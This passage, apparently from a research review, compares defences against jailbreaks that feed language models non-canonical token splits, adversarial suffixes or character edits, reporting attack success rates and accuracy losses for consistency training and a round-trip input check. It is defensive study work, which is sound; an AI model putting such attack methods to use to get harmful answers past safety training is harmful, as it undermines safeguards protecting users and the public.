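| OLMo-2-7B, canonical prompts only | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
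| OLMo-2-7B, outputs | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, hidden states | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, outputs | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hidden states | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, outputs | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, hidden states | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

OLMo lost about as much from training on canonical prompts as from training for output consistency, so most of its loss probably comes from fine-tuning itself. The two smaller models lost far more. A third version, which also compares hidden states along the answer, caused them the smallest losses, from 0.5 to 14 points.

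Wolf and colleagues also tried two attacks that change the text, one by appending a suffix to the request and the other by editing its characters. The OLMo figures come from a separate set of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model and training | Altered tokens | Added suffix | Edited characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, none | 0.400 | 0.655 | 0.500 |
| OLMo-2-7B, outputs | 0.028 | 0.816 | 0.416 |
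| OLMo-2-7B, hidden states | 0.032 | 0.455 | 0.467 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 0.320 | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, outputs | 0.005 | 0.225 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hidden states | 0.015 | 0.170 | 0.365 |
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 0.385 | 0.465 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-3-4B, outputs | 0.095 | 0.735 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B, hidden states | 0.040 | 0.245 | 0.155 |

Training for output consistency made two of the three models easier to attack with a suffix. Training for hidden-state consistency made these attacks less successful on all three, but the Gemma result is weak evidence. Gemma answered 41 percent of the attacks with broken text, such as a single repeated token, which Wolf and colleagues count as safe. The model had partly stopped working, as its math score also suggests.

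Random typing errors gave a clearer result. Eight random character substitutions in each harmful prompt raised the original OLMo model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 0.195. After either kind of consistency training, the rate was at most 0.010, although the training contained no misspellings. This transfer is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models process unfamiliar splits much like spelling errors. The training again had to include harmful prompts, since the model trained on harmless prompts alone gave unsafe answers at a rate of 0.265.

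### A guarantee compared with a measured reduction

The same experiments allow a rough comparison with a round-trip check at the input. The check accepts only the canonical sequence for a given text, so an attacker who isn't allowed to change the text succeeds only as often as the model normally gives unsafe answers to canonical prompts.

| Model | No protection | Input check, no training | Output consistency, no check |
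|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.320 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.385 | 0.030 | 0.095 |

On this attack, the check does about as well as training or better. It requires one decoding and one encoding per message, whereas training lowers accuracy by several points. The check also works no matter how long the attacker searches. The trained models' rates were measured using one search method with a fixed search budget, and a more thorough search could find sequences that the training didn't cover.

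The check doesn't stop misspelled requests, whose tokens are canonical, or protect copies of the model that other people run without it. The effect of training stays in the weights, though it may not be permanent. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the original OLMo model on an ordinary set of harmless instructions, attack success rose from 0.400 to 0.500. They don't report whether similar fine-tuning would undo consistency training.

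Ambiguity can also be useful, but a check would stop outside callers from using it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports that giving a model the same question in different tokens can lead it to correct answers it would otherwise miss. However, this worked no better than sampling several answers in the usual way with the same amount of compute. An operator who wants the extra variety can still retokenize prompts after the check.

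### Using both

The two approaches are compatible because they act at different points. None of these papers tests the full combination, but their results suggest how to build it.

1. In training, the developer varies the tokens of user messages, with harmful requests among them, and keeps the answers and the template's special tokens canonical.
2. During generation, the software permits only canonical output.
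3. At the input, the service runs the round-trip check on each outside message.

Training reduces the distortion caused by the output rule. Masking distorts a model's probabilities only where the model would otherwise have produced a non-canonical token, and a model trained this way rarely does. The rule is still necessary to guarantee canonical output. If each token had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being non-canonical, a 500-token answer would have a 39 percent chance of containing at least one non-canonical token.

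The input check, in turn, reduces what the model must be trained to handle. The remaining non-canonical sequences arise without an attacker, for example from a truncated prompt or where two messages are joined. They are probably closer to random splits, on which training works best, than to the worst splits an attacker could find.

Not every developer needs all three parts. A service that accepts only text and encodes each message itself already has the protection of the check, so robustness to token sequences alone would hardly justify the accuracy that the smaller models lost. Robustness training would mainly help such a service handle misspelled requests, but training directly on misspelled text might do that too. A developer who publishes weights can't rely on a check or an output rule, so training is the only one of the three that still works after release.

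A single-byte vocabulary would remove the ambiguity even there, because each string would have only one token sequence. But training could then no longer vary the tokenization, so a developer who wanted robustness to typing errors would have to change the training text itself.
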